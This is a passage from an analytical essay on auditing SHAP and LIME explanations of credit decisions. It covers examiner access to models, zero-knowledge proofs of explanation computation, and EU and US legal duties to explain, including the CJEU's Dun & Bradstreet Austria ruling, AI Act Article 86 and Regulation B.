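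The lower bound is a worst case, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that some explanations of small tables can be audited. But passing their audit does not make an explanation trustworthy. A lender could make the region each explanation covers so small that it contains only the applicant. The explanations would then never be wrong, but would only repeat the decisions.

These theorems don't cover SHAP, because a SHAP chart doesn't come with a region or a rule for other people, but that doesn't make it easier to audit. Applicants can check that the scores add up to the right total, but for the Lending Club applicant, any five numbers that add up to 0.14 would pass. Pooling more charts may not help either, because Günther and colleagues proved that, for flexible enough models, a SHAP chart places no limit on decisions about people who share no feature values with the applicant.

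### Fixed settings and access to the model

One reply to Bordt and colleagues is that a regulator could prescribe the method, the background data and the form in which lenders record each feature, and make lenders register these settings before they assess any applications. The form matters because grouping ages into ranges, for example, can change how highly age ranks. Other settings could be reasonable too, but the prescribed ones would only have to stop a lender from choosing its settings after seeing who complains, and make charts from different lenders easier to compare.

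Even with fixed settings, a lender could train several models and keep the one with the most convenient reasons, because retraining can change the top reason for a rejection. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner would find it hard to object to a model that predicts well.

Others have proposed technical defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025), against models built to mislead. Even a perfect defence of this kind would not solve the problem that Bordt and colleagues describe, because their examples use ordinary models and standard methods.

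Access to the model helps more. Bordt and colleagues first consider an examiner who can submit any hypothetical applicant and see the decision and the explanation. She can change only the postcode and see whether the decision changes, or compare approval rates between groups using her own data. She also avoids much of the difficulty Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg identified, because she can create applicants inside a region instead of waiting for them to apply. About 400 would be enough to estimate an explanation's error rate to within five percentage points, however small the region. They would have to resemble real applicants, though, or the estimate would depend on how the model treats unrealistic ones.

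Bordt and colleagues say that explanations are useless once an examiner can query the model. That seems right for explanations the bank supplies, but not for ones the examiner computes herself. A model may have hundreds of features, and attributions can suggest which to test first, as heat maps did for the letters on chest X-rays. Bordt and colleagues allow for this when they accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, as long as she designs and runs them.

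An examiner with the source code and training data can also check how the bank computed its explanations, retrain the model and try other settings. She could discover deliberate manipulation this way, but she couldn't show that one reasonable attribution method was correct and another wrong.

### Proving how an explanation was computed

Many lenders treat their models as trade secrets and would resist this much access. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method that lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a citizen who could prove that she qualifies for an income-based benefit without revealing how much she earns.

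*ExpProof* (2025) applies such proofs to LIME. The company first publishes *commitments* to its model's weights and to the random numbers that LIME will use, which hide these values but prevent the company from changing them later. The LIME settings are public. For each applicant, the company runs the model, generates the altered copies that LIME needs and fits the explanation. It then issues a proof that the decision came from the committed model and that the explanation is a valid LIME explanation of it. The proof can show that the result is within a stated margin of the best possible fit, so it doesn't need to repeat every step of the fitting.

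If applicants check their proofs against the same published commitments, the lender can't invent an explanation, use a different model for some people or rerun LIME until it gets a convenient answer. But it can choose its model and settings before it publishes the commitments. The proof also doesn't verify the applicant's data, so it wouldn't reveal that the lender had recorded the wrong income.

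The proof also doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. LIME can fit a straight line to a strongly curved model, and the company could prove that it had computed this poor explanation correctly. It could also produce a valid proof for a model built to give misleading explanations. A similar proof for SHAP would confirm the scores for the stated background data, but the lender could still have chosen that data to get the scores it wanted.

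### The Austrian credit case

None of the main legal duties to explain credit decisions in the European Union or the United States requires SHAP or approves it by name. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues wrote that the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, would eventually have to settle how far the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires explanations. It did so on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

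A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. But in its explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that showed very good credit standing and said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The Viennese court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was incorrect.

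That court appointed an expert, who thought the customer should receive the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges within which different data get the same value. So that she could check this, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Such a check is close to the outside audit that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg analyse, although having the formula would make it much easier.

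In a case about automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the judgment, says that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

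A plausible but false explanation is inadequate under the words "actually applied". SHAP scores alone also don't provide the information the Court suggested, which a lender can get by changing the applicant's data and rerunning the model. The judgment doesn't rule out SHAP as part of an explanation, but a lender that relies on a SHAP chart would have to show that the chart describes the procedure the lender used and that the customer can understand it.

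If a company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court set up this procedure to balance secrecy against access, not to audit models, but the procedure could give someone able to test the information, such as a court-appointed expert, access to it.

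### The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes credit assessment. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, Article 86 can apply when an employee makes the final decision. It doesn't specify a method of explanation.

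Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the delay until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that its system won't count as high-risk, and that Article 86 won't apply to it, until December 2027.

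The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) applies from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for human intervention, including a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the automated processing. The consumer can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. A SHAP chart might help an employee prepare the explanation, but nothing in the directive makes a chart sufficient.

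### American reasons for rejection and advice to bank supervisors

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually considered, but the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A list of reasons can therefore satisfy the rule without telling the applicant what would have changed the decision.

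The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a credit-scoring system to select the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who just reached the passing score. The commentary also accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results.

For a scorecard that adds up points for each factor, the first method ranks factors exactly as interventional SHAP does with all applicants as the background. The second corresponds to SHAP with a background of applicants who barely passed. A lender doesn't need SHAP here because it can read the points directly from the scorecard. In a boosted tree model with interactions, a factor has no separate number of points, so the lender can't apply the commentary's methods directly. If it used SHAP instead, it would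 have to justify that choice and its choice of background data, since the applicant could receive different reasons depending on which of the two backgrounds it used.

The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, advises bank supervisors but doesn't set legal duties for lenders. In *Managing explanations* (2025), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues discuss SHAP and LIME as available techniques and warn that their explanations can be inaccurate and unstable. They suggest that supervisors could allow models that are harder to explain if they perform better and the bank has adequate safeguards. If a model determines how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict it to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for its result. The minimum would limit the damage a model could do even if nobody could explain its predictions.
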